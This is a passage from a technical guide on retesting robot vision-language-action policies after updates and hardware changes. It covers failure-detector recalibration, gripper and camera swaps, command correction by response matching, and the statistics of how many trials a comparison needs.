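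Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage comes from setting a stricter threshold. With a 20% target, its detectors gave false alarms in 10.4% of successes on seen tasks and caught 58% of failures before or as they began. The constant conformal threshold gave almost the same trade-off with a 10% target, at 9.3% and 53%. A developer could therefore get some of the same protection from a conformal method by setting its target well below the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. However, the conformal methods always return a threshold, while Learn-then-Test returns none if no candidate passes its tests. With 80 successes and a 10% target, Learn-then-Test in this set-up would accept a threshold only if it raised at most one false alarm and also passed the test on failures. When it returns nothing, the developer learns before release that the detector or the data is not good enough.

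The policy stayed the same throughout these tests, so unseen tasks are only a stand-in for an update. The results still show that a threshold can fail badly when new rollouts differ from the calibration set, and that Learn-then-Test reduces but does not remove this risk. On unseen tasks, only 57% to 90% of the detectors met its target for catching failures in time.

Developers can also make the calibration set more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions, reran the unchanged policy, and used the new rollouts to train and calibrate a SAFE detector. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching failures and penalizes false alarms, averaged over nine threshold settings.

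| Policy and setting | Alarm in every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| $\pi_0$, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every case. But for $\pi_0$ on the real arm, both did worse by this measure than an alarm that always sounds, because most of those rollouts failed. Varied rollouts make the calibration set more like real use, but Rajaprakash and colleagues note that this does not restore the conformal guarantee. After a policy update, developers have to rerun the varied scenes, because the old recordings contain the old policy's activations.

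### Why recalibration needs its own tests

Changing a threshold changes when the robot stops, so recalibration is an update to the safety system. Raising the threshold can only delay an alarm or remove it. Suppose the score in a failing rollout reaches 0.5 after four seconds and 0.7 after six, and the robot knocks over a glass after five. If recalibration moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the failure still counts as detected in the test report, but the alarm comes one second after the robot hits the glass.

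As with takeover calls, only timely alarms should count, so testers have to mark when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues had a vision-language model do this for about one cent per failed rollout. Such labels can also improve a retrained detector. SAFE treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, including those when the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows one example where this made the alarm come too early and another where it made the alarm come too late.

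A high AUROC does not replace these counts, because it measures only how well a detector ranks failures above successes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple probe on OpenVLA's activations and reached an AUROC of 0.972. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from rollouts with unaltered images, the same probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per rollout on those images.

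The two figures measure different things. The AUROC measured whether, in failed rollouts with part of the camera image blacked out, the last 15 steps before a failure scored higher than earlier ones. The threshold was also set on single steps. In a 300-step rollout, 5% is 15 steps, enough for several warnings even when nothing is wrong. A conformal threshold avoids this particular mistake by using the highest score from each rollout.

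Both figures are imperfect estimates. OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unaltered images, so some of the warnings may have been correct. The training and test rollouts also shared tasks, starting states and a random seed. AUROC fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it.

Elapsed time can make a useless detector look good. Failed rollouts in simulation usually run until the time limit, while successful ones end early. On LIBERO-Spatial, Jadhav and colleagues calculated that a simple timer would flag every failure and raise false alarms in 10.1% of successes. When they compared scores only up to the length of the shortest success, the timer's AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than chance. Developers should apply the same cutoff when they compare a detector before and after an update, especially if the new policy finishes tasks faster.

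The meaning of an alarm also changes when the policy improves. If a share $f$ of rollouts fail, the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures, and its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, then the share of alarms that are correct is at least

$$\frac{f\beta}{f\beta+(1-f)\alpha}$$

In Podolinsky and colleagues' data, about 58% of rollouts failed. With $\beta$ at 35% and $\alpha$ at 20%, at least 71% of alarms would be correct. If an update cut the failure rate to 10% while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, that guaranteed minimum would drop to 16%. Operators who respond to mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

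### Keep, recalibrate, refit, retrain or withdraw

Developers can first check the manifest to see whether the detector's input layer still exists and has the same size. If it does, they run the new policy while the detector only logs its scores, as in the test of takeover triggers. They need both successes and failures, so they may have to include difficult scenes. They should divide the rollouts into separate sets for refitting, calibration and the final check, because a threshold tends to look better on the rollouts used to set it than on new ones.

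| Result with the new policy | Action |
|---|---|
| Ranking, false alarms, missed failures and warning time all stay within their limits | Keep the detector and its threshold |
| Ranking is as good as before, but there are too many false alarms or missed failures | Recalibrate on the new policy's successes |
| Ranking has fallen, but refitting the last layer restores it on fresh rollouts | Refit the last layer, then recalibrate |
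| Refitting does not restore the ranking, or the detector cannot be attached | Retrain the whole detector, then recalibrate |
| The retrained detector still misses its limits, or there are too few failures to judge it | Withdraw the detector |

Every action except withdrawal ends with the same check of false alarms, missed failures and warning time for each task. Developers should set limits for these measures before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever the recalibrated detector achieves.

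Refitting the last layer makes sense when there are only a few dozen labelled outcomes. If a detector keeps refitting itself in use, its weights change after every rollout, so no test report describes the version now running. Developers can limit this problem by saving each version and releasing a new one only after it passes the final check.

Computing time is rarely a reason to avoid full retraining. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card and calibrated it in under two milliseconds. Collecting failures takes much more effort. Each of their calibration sets alone contained about 100 failures, and a policy that fails once in 20 attempts would need around 2,000 rollouts to produce that many.

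Withdrawing the detector means its alarms no longer count as safety evidence, even if the software keeps running. The robot then needs some other protection, such as constant human supervision or a lower speed limit enforced outside the policy. If neither is practical, the developer can return to the previous policy together with the detector and threshold that were tested with it.

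## Retesting after a change of gripper, arm, camera, controller or action space

A new gripper or camera bracket doesn't change the policy's weights, so the checkpoint hash stays the same. But the policy receives different images, or its commands produce different motions, and either can make old test results unreliable.

### Five policies on altered robots

Hwang and colleagues tested five public policies in LIBERO simulation, usually changing one part of the robot at a time. They ran each policy on each robot for 120 episodes, three for each of 40 tasks. The training robot was a Franka Panda arm with its standard gripper. In the table of successes below, the base frame is the coordinate system that defines directions such as "forward", and the controller gain scales how strongly the arm responds to a command.

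| Robot | X-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | $\tau_0$-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setup | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| New gripper (OnRobot 2FG7) | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| New arm (UR5e) | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| Base frame turned 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Controller gain halved | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |

The new gripper made every policy fail most of its episodes. Two other industrial grippers had a similar effect, leaving at most 30 successes. A scripted program could lift a bowl with each gripper, so the grippers were capable of that grasp.

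With the new arm, the four policies that use a wrist camera lost at most 19% of their successes, while OpenVLA lost 61%. OpenVLA receives only an outside view, which shows much of the arm, but it also differs from the other policies in design, so the camera may not be the only cause.

The same team later tested eight public policies in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026), while also varying the lens, lighting, tablecloth and object colours. Changes of gripper and base frame again caused most of the losses. Across 18 simulated setups with at least one of those two changes, the best policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 76 of 360 episodes.

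### Why the same gripper causes different failures

A simulator can give one gripper the appearance of another. Hwang and colleagues used this to test the new gripper's appearance and mechanics separately, running 100 LIBERO-Spatial episodes for each combination of the two.

| What changed | X-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 | $\tau_0$-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| Appearance only | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
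| Mechanics only | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed almost every time when only the gripper's appearance changed. GR00T and $\tau_0$-VLA lost more performance when the gripper looked the same but had different mechanics. The test does not fully separate appearance from mechanics, because the new gripper is 42 mm longer. This puts the wrist camera, which sits behind the gripper, farther from the object during a grasp, even when the image shows the old gripper.

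The cause of the failure affects which repair works. The team tried two repairs that need no retraining. One edits the wrist image to show the old gripper. The other moves the wrist camera towards the fingers, aligns the starting position and rescales the reported gripper opening. In the original tests of 12 policy-gripper pairs, editing the image worked better wherever appearance had caused the larger loss, and adjusting the setup worked better wherever mechanics had caused it. With the 2FG7, for example, image editing raised $\pi_{0.5}$ from 1 success to 39 and adjusting the setup raised GR00T from 17 to 65, but both policies still did much worse than with the old gripper.

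A diagnosis made with one gripper may not hold for another. GR00T lost more performance from mechanics with two grippers and more from appearance with the third. For $\tau_0$-VLA with one gripper, the two losses were almost equal, and their order reversed when the team repeated the test. Developers should compare the repairs directly. They should not assume that two repairs are better than one, because X-VLA succeeded 50 times on one gripper with edited images alone and only 16 times with both repairs.

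Changing the gripper can add hazards as well as failures. When GR00T ran with the new gripper's mechanics, its housing touched a neighbouring dish in 17 of 100 episodes, compared with 6 for the old gripper. These policies command the gripper only to open or close, so the gripper's own setting determines how hard it squeezes. Lowering the 2FG7's force from 140 newtons to about 20 made little difference to X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ but cut GR00T's successes from 29 to 14 in the mechanics-only test. A developer who reduces grip force to protect people's fingers therefore needs to check for dropped objects.

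Even new finger pads can affect a policy's performance. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine policies under 11 kinds of hardware change in 881,500 simulated episodes. With the largest pads, no policy put a mug in a microwave more than twice in 22 episodes. In the cases they examined, the robot grasped the mug but dropped it on the way. The pads narrowed the gripper's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm, so checking that an object still fits between the fingers would not have predicted the drops.

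### Response matching

If a robot's base frame is turned by 15° and the software does not account for it, a command to move 10 cm forward also carries the gripper 2.6 cm sideways. Response matching, a method from Hwang and colleagues, measures such an error and corrects the commands without changing the policy's weights:

1. From a fixed starting position, send six short commands, one in each direction along the three axes of movement. Return to the starting position before each one.
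2. Record the gripper's displacement $\Delta p_i$ after each command $c_i$.
3. Find the matrix $M$ that best converts the commands into the displacements.
4. Do the same on the original robot to obtain its matrix, $M_0$.

In the third step, the best matrix is the one that gives the smallest total squared error over the six commands:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} \|M c_i - \Delta p_i\|^2$$

On the original robot, a command $a$ produced the movement $M_0 a$. If the software multiplies the command by a correction $C$, the new robot moves by $MCa$. The movements match when $MC = M_0$, which gives

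$$C = M^{-1} M_0$$

If the frame is turned, $C$ turns each command back by the same angle. If the new robot moves half as far as the old one for the same command, $M = M_0/2$ and $C$ doubles the command. For commands that rotate the gripper, the method uses only the rotation part of $C$.

The probes measured a 15° turn as 14.5° and a 30° turn as 29.7°. The table shows successes out of 120 with the frame turned 15°.

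| Correction | $\pi_{0.5}$ | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | $\tau_0$-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Response matching | 110 | 87 | 113 | 114 |
| Exact angle supplied | 108 | 97 | 110 | 116 |

For three policies, six short movements worked about as well as knowing the exact angle. OpenVLA had ten fewer successes, though chance could explain that difference.

Response matching was less effective when the gain was halved, raising $\pi_{0.5}$ from 23 successes to only 80. Carrying out ten actions per call instead of 50 raised the count to 109, and doing both raised it to 117. Getting new images more often let the policy correct movements that fell short, but it did not solve the frame error, because the policy kept sending its corrections in the wrong direction. With ten actions per call and no response matching, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 83 times at 15° and only 29 times at 30°.

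Response matching cannot correct an unfamiliar image, a poor grip or a moved camera. It also assumes that one matrix describes the robot's response throughout the workspace, which may not hold for an arm with a loose joint. Hwang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with turns of up to 30° and gains from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. Developers should run the probes on the original robot before dismantling it, because they need $M_0$ to calculate $C$.

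The correction can also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues' self-calibrating system, which plans grasps from measured geometry instead of using a VLA policy, was tested after a 90° frame change. It succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes when it measured the new setup, but in none of 20 when it used its old calibration. Full calibration took thousands of simulator steps, but a check for drift took only about 90, so running that check before reusing a calibration is practical.

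### Comparing images before the first rollout

Hwang and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate visual risk without running any tasks. They took the first image of 20 episodes on the old and new robots, with the same tasks and starting states, and passed each image through the policy's own vision encoder. For each camera, they averaged the encoder's features into one vector $f(x)$ per image and calculated

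$$d = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left[1-\cos\big(f(x_j^{\text{new}}), f(x_j^{\text{old}})\big)\right]$$

The result is zero when the two vectors in each pair point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. With wrist images, success tended to fall more when this value was larger. The rank correlation was −0.76 for X-VLA and between −0.54 and −0.61 for the other three policies with wrist cameras. For OpenVLA, which had only the outside view, the correlation was 0.02.

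The score is useful for deciding which setup to test first but not for approving one. When the team used it to predict whether success would drop significantly, it was right for 76% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s setups, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 91%. The score did better than that simple rule only for X-VLA.

It also misses mechanical faults. For GR00T, changing only the gripper's mechanics gave a score of 0.002 and changing the arm gave 0.004, but the policy lost most of its successes after the gripper change and few after the arm change. A turned frame or an altered gain doesn't affect the first image, so developers need the probe motions to detect those faults.

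### Moved and rotated cameras

Policies differ in which camera they depend on most. Rotating the outside camera by 2° reduced X-VLA's successes from 116 to 101, and rotating it by 10° reduced them to 10. Rotating the wrist camera by 10° reduced them only to 113. The same wrist rotation hardly affected $\tau_0$-VLA but reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s successes from 108 to 63. A tolerance such as "recheck after 5 degrees" therefore has to be set for a specific camera and policy.

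Tests on real robots show similar sensitivity. *WARP-VLA* (2026) moved the wrist camera on an xArm6 using 3D-printed mounts, after which $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 36.7% success. A version with a network that adapts the altered images reached 48.7%, compared with 80% with the camera in its normal place. On another arm, *CoRe-VLA* (2026) moved the outside camera by 0.4 to 1.6 metres. When the task was to pick up the object nearest a basket, the robot picked up a cup visible to its wrist camera instead. The grasp could still look competent, so testers have to check which object the robot picked up.

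Training with varied viewpoints can make a policy much less sensitive to camera changes. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that unfamiliar camera positions reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate by 16 percentage points in simulation, but reduced that of a policy designed for changing cameras by less than one point.

The benefit of training on altered scenes may not extend to other hardware changes. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on such scenes. The extra training raised average success with a moved outside camera from 59.0% to 78.7%. For every other kind of change, including a moved wrist camera and a turned command frame, the two versions scored within two points of each other. A good score on LIBERO-plus is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a new controller or gripper.

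### Absolute and relative commands

X-VLA's results with a turned frame and a halved gain look surprising until one considers its outputs. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to express a chunk of actions:

- Absolute actions are target positions in the robot's base frame.
- Relative actions measure every target from the position at which the policy made its prediction.
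- Delta actions measure each step from wherever the arm has reached when the controller sends that command.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that if the arm slips, say, 1 cm during a chunk, a delta command carries that error into every later target, while an absolute command sends the arm back towards the intended position. This explains how X-VLA, which uses absolute targets, could succeed 114 times with the frame turned 15°, when the other policies each succeeded between 18 and 74 times.

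Cui and colleagues found the same pattern across rotations of 2° to 25°. X-VLA averaged 96.8% success, while the other eight policies averaged between 46.0% and 78.1%. The policies also differ in training data and chunk length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of absolute targets. X-VLA did worse with larger rotations, averaging only 45% in Hwang and colleagues' later tests at 45° and 90°.

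Absolute commands can make a policy sensitive to errors in the reported hand position. When Cui and colleagues added large errors to that reading, X-VLA, which uses it to choose its targets, lost 19.9 percentage points, while the other policies lost little or nothing. Developers should therefore pay particular attention to the accuracy of the reported position when a policy uses absolute commands, and to the direction and size of movements when it uses relative ones.

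Switching representation requires retraining, because the network has to learn different outputs. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared representations in more than 13,000 real rollouts and in simulation in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*. Their flow-matching policies averaged 88.0 points for task performance with relative joint commands and 79.6 with absolute ones. When the commands specified the gripper's position instead, the policies averaged 82.9 with relative commands and 71.9 with absolute ones. So the representation that performs better on matching hardware may also be more vulnerable to a turned frame.

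The reference point for a relative command matters as well. If each step in a chunk starts from the previous predicted step, errors accumulate:

$$E_k = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_k$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the error in step $i$ and $E_k$ is the position error after $k$ steps. If every target starts from the position at the beginning of the chunk, the error at step $k$ is only $\epsilon_k$. Feng and colleagues showed that the first method can multiply the prediction error over the whole chunk by up to about $(2k+1)/\pi$, or 32 times for 50 actions. In their real-robot tests, measuring from the start of the chunk improved performance by roughly ten points on average.

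The best execution horizon also changed with the representation. The team chose to execute 30 actions from each chunk of 60 for relative commands and all 60 for absolute ones. At 30 actions a second, the robot acts without new images for one second with relative commands and two with absolute ones. A developer who changes the representation therefore has to choose the horizon again and repeat any test that depends on the robot's reaction time.

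Overall scores can hide trade-offs between action spaces. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports 85.8% success on LIBERO-plus with delta commands and 61.1% with absolute ones, but absolute commands did better when the robot's starting pose changed.

### A different control rate

Some relative policies learn to output larger movements than needed, because the next command arrives before the arm has finished the current one. Cui and colleagues found that the arm completed about 17% of each commanded movement at the usual 20 commands a second, and about 64% at five commands a second. When they replayed one chunk of eight commands, the gripper travelled 4.8 cm at the usual rate and 17.4 cm at the slower one. Average success across policies fell by 78 percentage points at the slower rate.

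The longer movements came less often, so the arm's achievable speed hardly changed, and a speed test alone would miss the overshoot. Executing fewer actions per call helped considerably because the policy received images more often. At five commands a second, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 10% of its normal success rate when it executed eight actions per call and 80% when it executed two. Higher command rates need tests too. At 100 commands a second, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 92.9% of the time with its normal settings, but 49.0% when it had to execute full chunks.

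Developers sometimes speed up a robot to save time. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), tripling the execution speed left success on an insertion task at 19 of 20 trials, but on a longer task with tape and a drawer, it fell from 19 to 5. Retraining at a higher command rate can also lower success. *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that X-VLA's average success fell from 41.0% to 21.9% when its developers trained it for 100 commands a second instead of 25. They had repeated each camera image to fill the gaps, so the same image appeared with different correct actions, and the policy learned small, hesitant movements.

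### Extra joints and unfamiliar robots

Adding a second arm or a hand with more joints adds numbers to each action. Some policies, including $\pi_0$, use a fixed-length action vector with spare places for robots that need them. The software may therefore accept the new robot without an error even though the network has never learned to control it. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) note in *Cloak* that supporting a new robot usually takes more training data or another trained module. Li and Peng (2025) found in *Embodiment Transfer Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* that token-based policies struggle when several robots work together, and they used synthetic data to prepare a policy for its new body.

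A policy that receives no preparation for a new robot body can be useless or dangerous. *LAP* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, MolmoAct and the base version of $\pi_{0.5}$ consistently failed to produce meaningful motions on several unfamiliar real robots. In one setting, it excluded public policies from the comparison because their commands were unsafe. The first run on a new body should therefore be in simulation or with the motors disabled, so that developers can inspect the commands before the robot moves.

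### Evidence from real robots

Nearly all of the gripper-swap evidence above comes from simulation. Hwang and colleagues approximated parts of the new gripper with simple boxes, and their image editing used exact depth data that a real camera does not supply. Cui and colleagues changed only one part at a time, and their severity levels do not represent measured wear. These studies are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting a particular robot's success rate.

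Hardware tests by Piseno and colleagues give some support to the finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ depends heavily on the gripper's appearance. They fine-tuned the model for one gripper and measured how much of each task it completed, in 48 trials per robot. The average fell from 89.3% with that gripper to 69.0% with a different gripper and 54.4% with a five-fingered hand. Another version, trained and run with the gripper hidden from the wrist image, scored 85.1% with the different gripper and 81.8% with the hand. Both versions used the same method to convert commands for the new fingers, so the conversion method doesn't explain the difference between them.

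Skrodelis's University of Tartu master's thesis, *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* (2026), seems to offer contrary evidence. Skrodelis adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ to a real UR5e arm for a pick-and-place task. The unadapted policy did not work, and Skrodelis trained 87 checkpoints to get one that did. In familiar conditions it completed 80% of the task on average, and it still performed well by this measure after a gripper change. Moving the wrist camera reduced performance more than moving the camera at the robot's shoulder.

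But across 17 altered conditions, average progress was 40%, and no trial completed the task. Progress scores can therefore make a hardware change look safer than it is. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports that on a real robot with unfamiliar hardware, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the correct cube in 80% of trials but never grasped one. The gripper result from Tartu suggests that some swaps harm performance less than the simulated ones, but it doesn't justify skipping full task tests.

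### What to check, in order

It makes sense to start with the checks that do not need the policy, because they are quick and can reveal faults before the robot attempts a task.

1. Reproduce an earlier result on the old robot, then run the probe motions there and save its response matrix.
2. Record the new parts, camera positions, grip force and control rate in the manifest. Include any correction to the images or commands, since each is now part of the executable policy. The same record may help establish whether the law treats the robot as new.
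3. Without the policy, measure the new robot's reach, top speed, contact force and stopping distance. A longer gripper may cross a boundary set for the old one, and a heavier one hits harder at the same speed.
4. Run the probe motions at low speed. Correct any errors in direction, distance or timing before using the policy.
5. Compare the first images from every camera, and check that the policy receives them in the right order. Give the setups with the largest differences priority in testing.
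6. Run every task with harmless objects, at reduced speed only if the policy has passed tests at that speed, and then at the intended speed. Count completed tasks, drops, wrong objects and contact with anything nearby. If a repair is necessary, compare the candidates on the same starting states.
7. Repeat the hazard and refusal tests on the final setup, and recheck the takeover score and failure detector. New images can change their inputs even when the policy and the threshold are the same.

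## Deciding how many trials an update needs

Trials on a real robot are slow, so developers would like to skip them when an update barely changes the policy's actions. The quantization tests showed that the average difference in actions predicts success poorly. Developers can still prove a limit on how much a small difference can affect success, but the limit is too loose to replace trials for a robot that acts many times per task.

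### What a small change in actions guarantees

Given the same images and instruction, each version of a policy assigns a probability to every possible action chunk $a$. The total-variation distance between the two versions is half the sum of the differences:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|p_{\text{new}}(a) - p_{\text{old}}(a)\big|$$

If the old version chooses between two grasps with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and the new one with 0.72 and 0.28, the distance is 0.02. Suppose a computer draws one chunk for each version and makes the draws match as often as the probabilities allow. The chunks then differ with probability $D$, which leads to a bound on the change in the failure rate:

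1. Start both versions from the same scene and expose them to the same chance events.
2. At each call, draw the two chunks in this matched way.
3. As long as the chunks are the same, both robots move identically and receive the same images.
4. The outcomes can therefore differ only if the chunks differ at some call. Add up the chances of a first difference at each call.

$$|F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[D_t]$$

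Here $F$ is the probability of failure, $T$ is the number of calls, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ averages over the situations that the old policy reaches. In principle, a developer could calculate the bound from recordings of old rollouts, without moving the robot. The same bound holds for collisions or any other outcome.

Suppose a rollout takes 60 calls and the distance averages 0.02 per call. The sum is 1.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability can change by more than 1. If the distance never exceeds 0.02, a tighter version of the argument gives $1-0.98^{60}$, or 0.70, which is hardly better. The average distance has to stay below 0.01/60, or about 0.00017, to guarantee that the failure rate rises by at most one percentage point. For a single command that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm, this means its mean can shift by only 0.0004 mm.

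The bound is so loose because it assumes any changed chunk could turn a success into a failure. Most changes are harmless, as the 8-bit policies showed, but the calculation cannot separate them from the harmful ones.

Deterministic policies make the problem worse. A policy such as OpenVLA-OFT always gives the same command for the same input, so the distance between two versions on each call is 0 if their commands match exactly and 1 if they differ at all. Shifting every command by a thousandth of a millimetre therefore brings the sum over 60 calls to 60. Measuring the difference in millimetres would be more sensible, but then the developer has to know how errors grow. If each call adds 0.01 mm and multiplies the existing error by 1.1, the error after 60 calls is about 30 mm. If the factor is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1 mm. A fixed factor also can't describe what happens when a small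 error decides whether the gripper catches the rim of a cup or misses it.

### Certified limits on the weights

Another approach limits the weights instead of the actions. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a minimum and maximum value. The software passes these ranges through the network to find the worst possible output for each test input, which takes at most four times as long as running the network once. Developers can then train on any data by any method. If they move every weight that leaves the box back to its edge, the requirement still holds and they don't need to test it again.

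The certificate needs an allowance for the limited number $N$ of test inputs. For accuracy and a confidence of $1-\beta$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

At 95% confidence, this comes to 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 inputs, and reducing it to one point takes about 15,000.

The method works on small models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified an image classifier (two small convolutional layers and one dense layer), the final layer of a larger classifier, and single layers that classify text using the frozen outputs of language models. The calculated ranges become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, so the permitted changes to the early layers of a large network can shrink almost to nothing. The guarantee can also prevent learning. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task was 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when the team shaped the box in advance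 using data from that task.

A VLA policy has billions of weights in many layers, and nobody has shown a useful certificate at that size. Such a certificate would also cover only the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, while a collision depends on a sequence of inputs that the policy's own movements help create. The method looks better suited to a small monitor, such as Jadhav and colleagues' failure detector, which refits only 130 weights after each rollout. A box could limit those changes while the policy stays the same.

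### What zero harmful events can show

Without a useful guarantee, developers have to run trials. If a harmful event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero events in 300 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 1%. A single event raises the limit by more than half.

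| Independent trials | Upper limit with no events | Upper limit with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A limit of 1% is weak for a busy robot, since at 30 tasks an hour it allows a harmful event about every three hours. The test is also hard to pass, because a policy with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a harmful event. To have an 80% chance, a policy needs a true rate of about one in 1,300.

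Repeating a trial from the same starting state adds less information than running one from a new state. If the layout fully determines the outcome, 30 trials in each of ten layouts count as only ten trials, and observing zero events gives an upper bound of 26% on the event rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes 6,000 simulated rollouts, three from each of 2,000 starting scenes, and correctly groups them by scene in its confidence intervals for success rates.

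### Non-inferiority margins and paired starts

For ordinary task success, the developer usually wants to show that the new version is not much worse than the old one. Before the test, they should set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will accept. The update passes only if the confidence interval for the change in success rate rules out a loss that large. Unlike an equivalence test, a non-inferiority test doesn't fail an update for being much better.

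Running both versions from the same starts makes the comparison more precise, because a hard start affects both. What matters then is the share of pairs $\psi$ in which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are truly equal, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin. This formula allows a 5% chance of approving an update whose true loss equals the margin.

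| Pairs with different outcomes | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 250 | 690 |
| 20% | 120 | 490 | 1,370 |
| 30% | 190 | 740 | 2,060 |

The same policy can produce different outcomes from the same seed even when its weights haven't changed. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$ to correct a misread instruction and tested the result in simulation. When they reran unchanged weights from the same seeds, about a third of the paired outcomes changed. They calculated that if 30% of pairs differ, a test with 32 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points, while one with 256 pairs can detect changes of about 10.

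On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 rollouts, then in only 8 of 16 when rerun from the same seeds. A standard test gives $p = 0.031$, normally counted as a significant loss. One false alarm is unsurprising among dozens of comparisons, but a developer who ran only this one might have rejected a harmless update. Running the old version twice from the same seeds shows how much results can differ without any update.

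The starting scenes also have to actually match. Hwang and colleagues found that furniture placement in LIBERO is random, so two runs from the "same" state can begin with different scenes. On a real robot, photographs or markings on the table can help people restore a layout, but small differences will remain.

### Regressions hidden by the average

*RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language model that controls a simulated robot by calling perception and planning tools. The model is not a VLA policy, but the same way of counting trials applies. The paper used 800 pairs of trials to compare the model before and after this training, with the same task and starting state within each pair.

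| | New version succeeded | New version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 431 | 31 |
| Old version failed | 155 | 183 |

Success rose from 57.8% to 73.3%, a gain of 15.5 points. In that change, 155 failures became successes and 31 successes became failures. The average would have risen by the same amount with 124 new successes and no new failures. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests how policies respond to changes in a scene, measures such losses with conditional regression, the share of earlier successes that now fail. Here it is 31 of 462, or 6.7%. Li and colleagues report that regressions were concentrated in long tasks and tasks that need precision.

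The exact McNemar test shows whether gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain. If the update made no difference overall, each changed pair would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With $g$ gains and $r$ losses, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{\,g+r}}\sum_{k=0}^{\min(g,r)}\binom{g+r}{k}$$

For 155 gains and 31 losses, the p-value is far below one in a billion. Another experiment in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* had 19 gains and 8 losses, which gives a p-value of 0.052. Even a ratio of more than two to one can therefore be weak evidence when the numbers are small.

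The 31 losses matter even when the overall result is strong, but some of them may be noise. The developer can repeat each lost case about ten times with both versions. If the old version succeeds nine times and the new one twice, the regression is almost certainly real. These repeats are for diagnosis and should not enter the main comparison, because the developer chose the cases for their bad results. Harmful contact needs its own paired count, since the robot can complete a case with both versions but hit something only with the new one.

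### Stopping a comparison early

An ordinary significance test is designed for a number of trials chosen in advance. If developers test at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test that permits a check after every trial. It works like a betting account that starts at $X_0 = 1$. After each pair of trials, the software updates the account:

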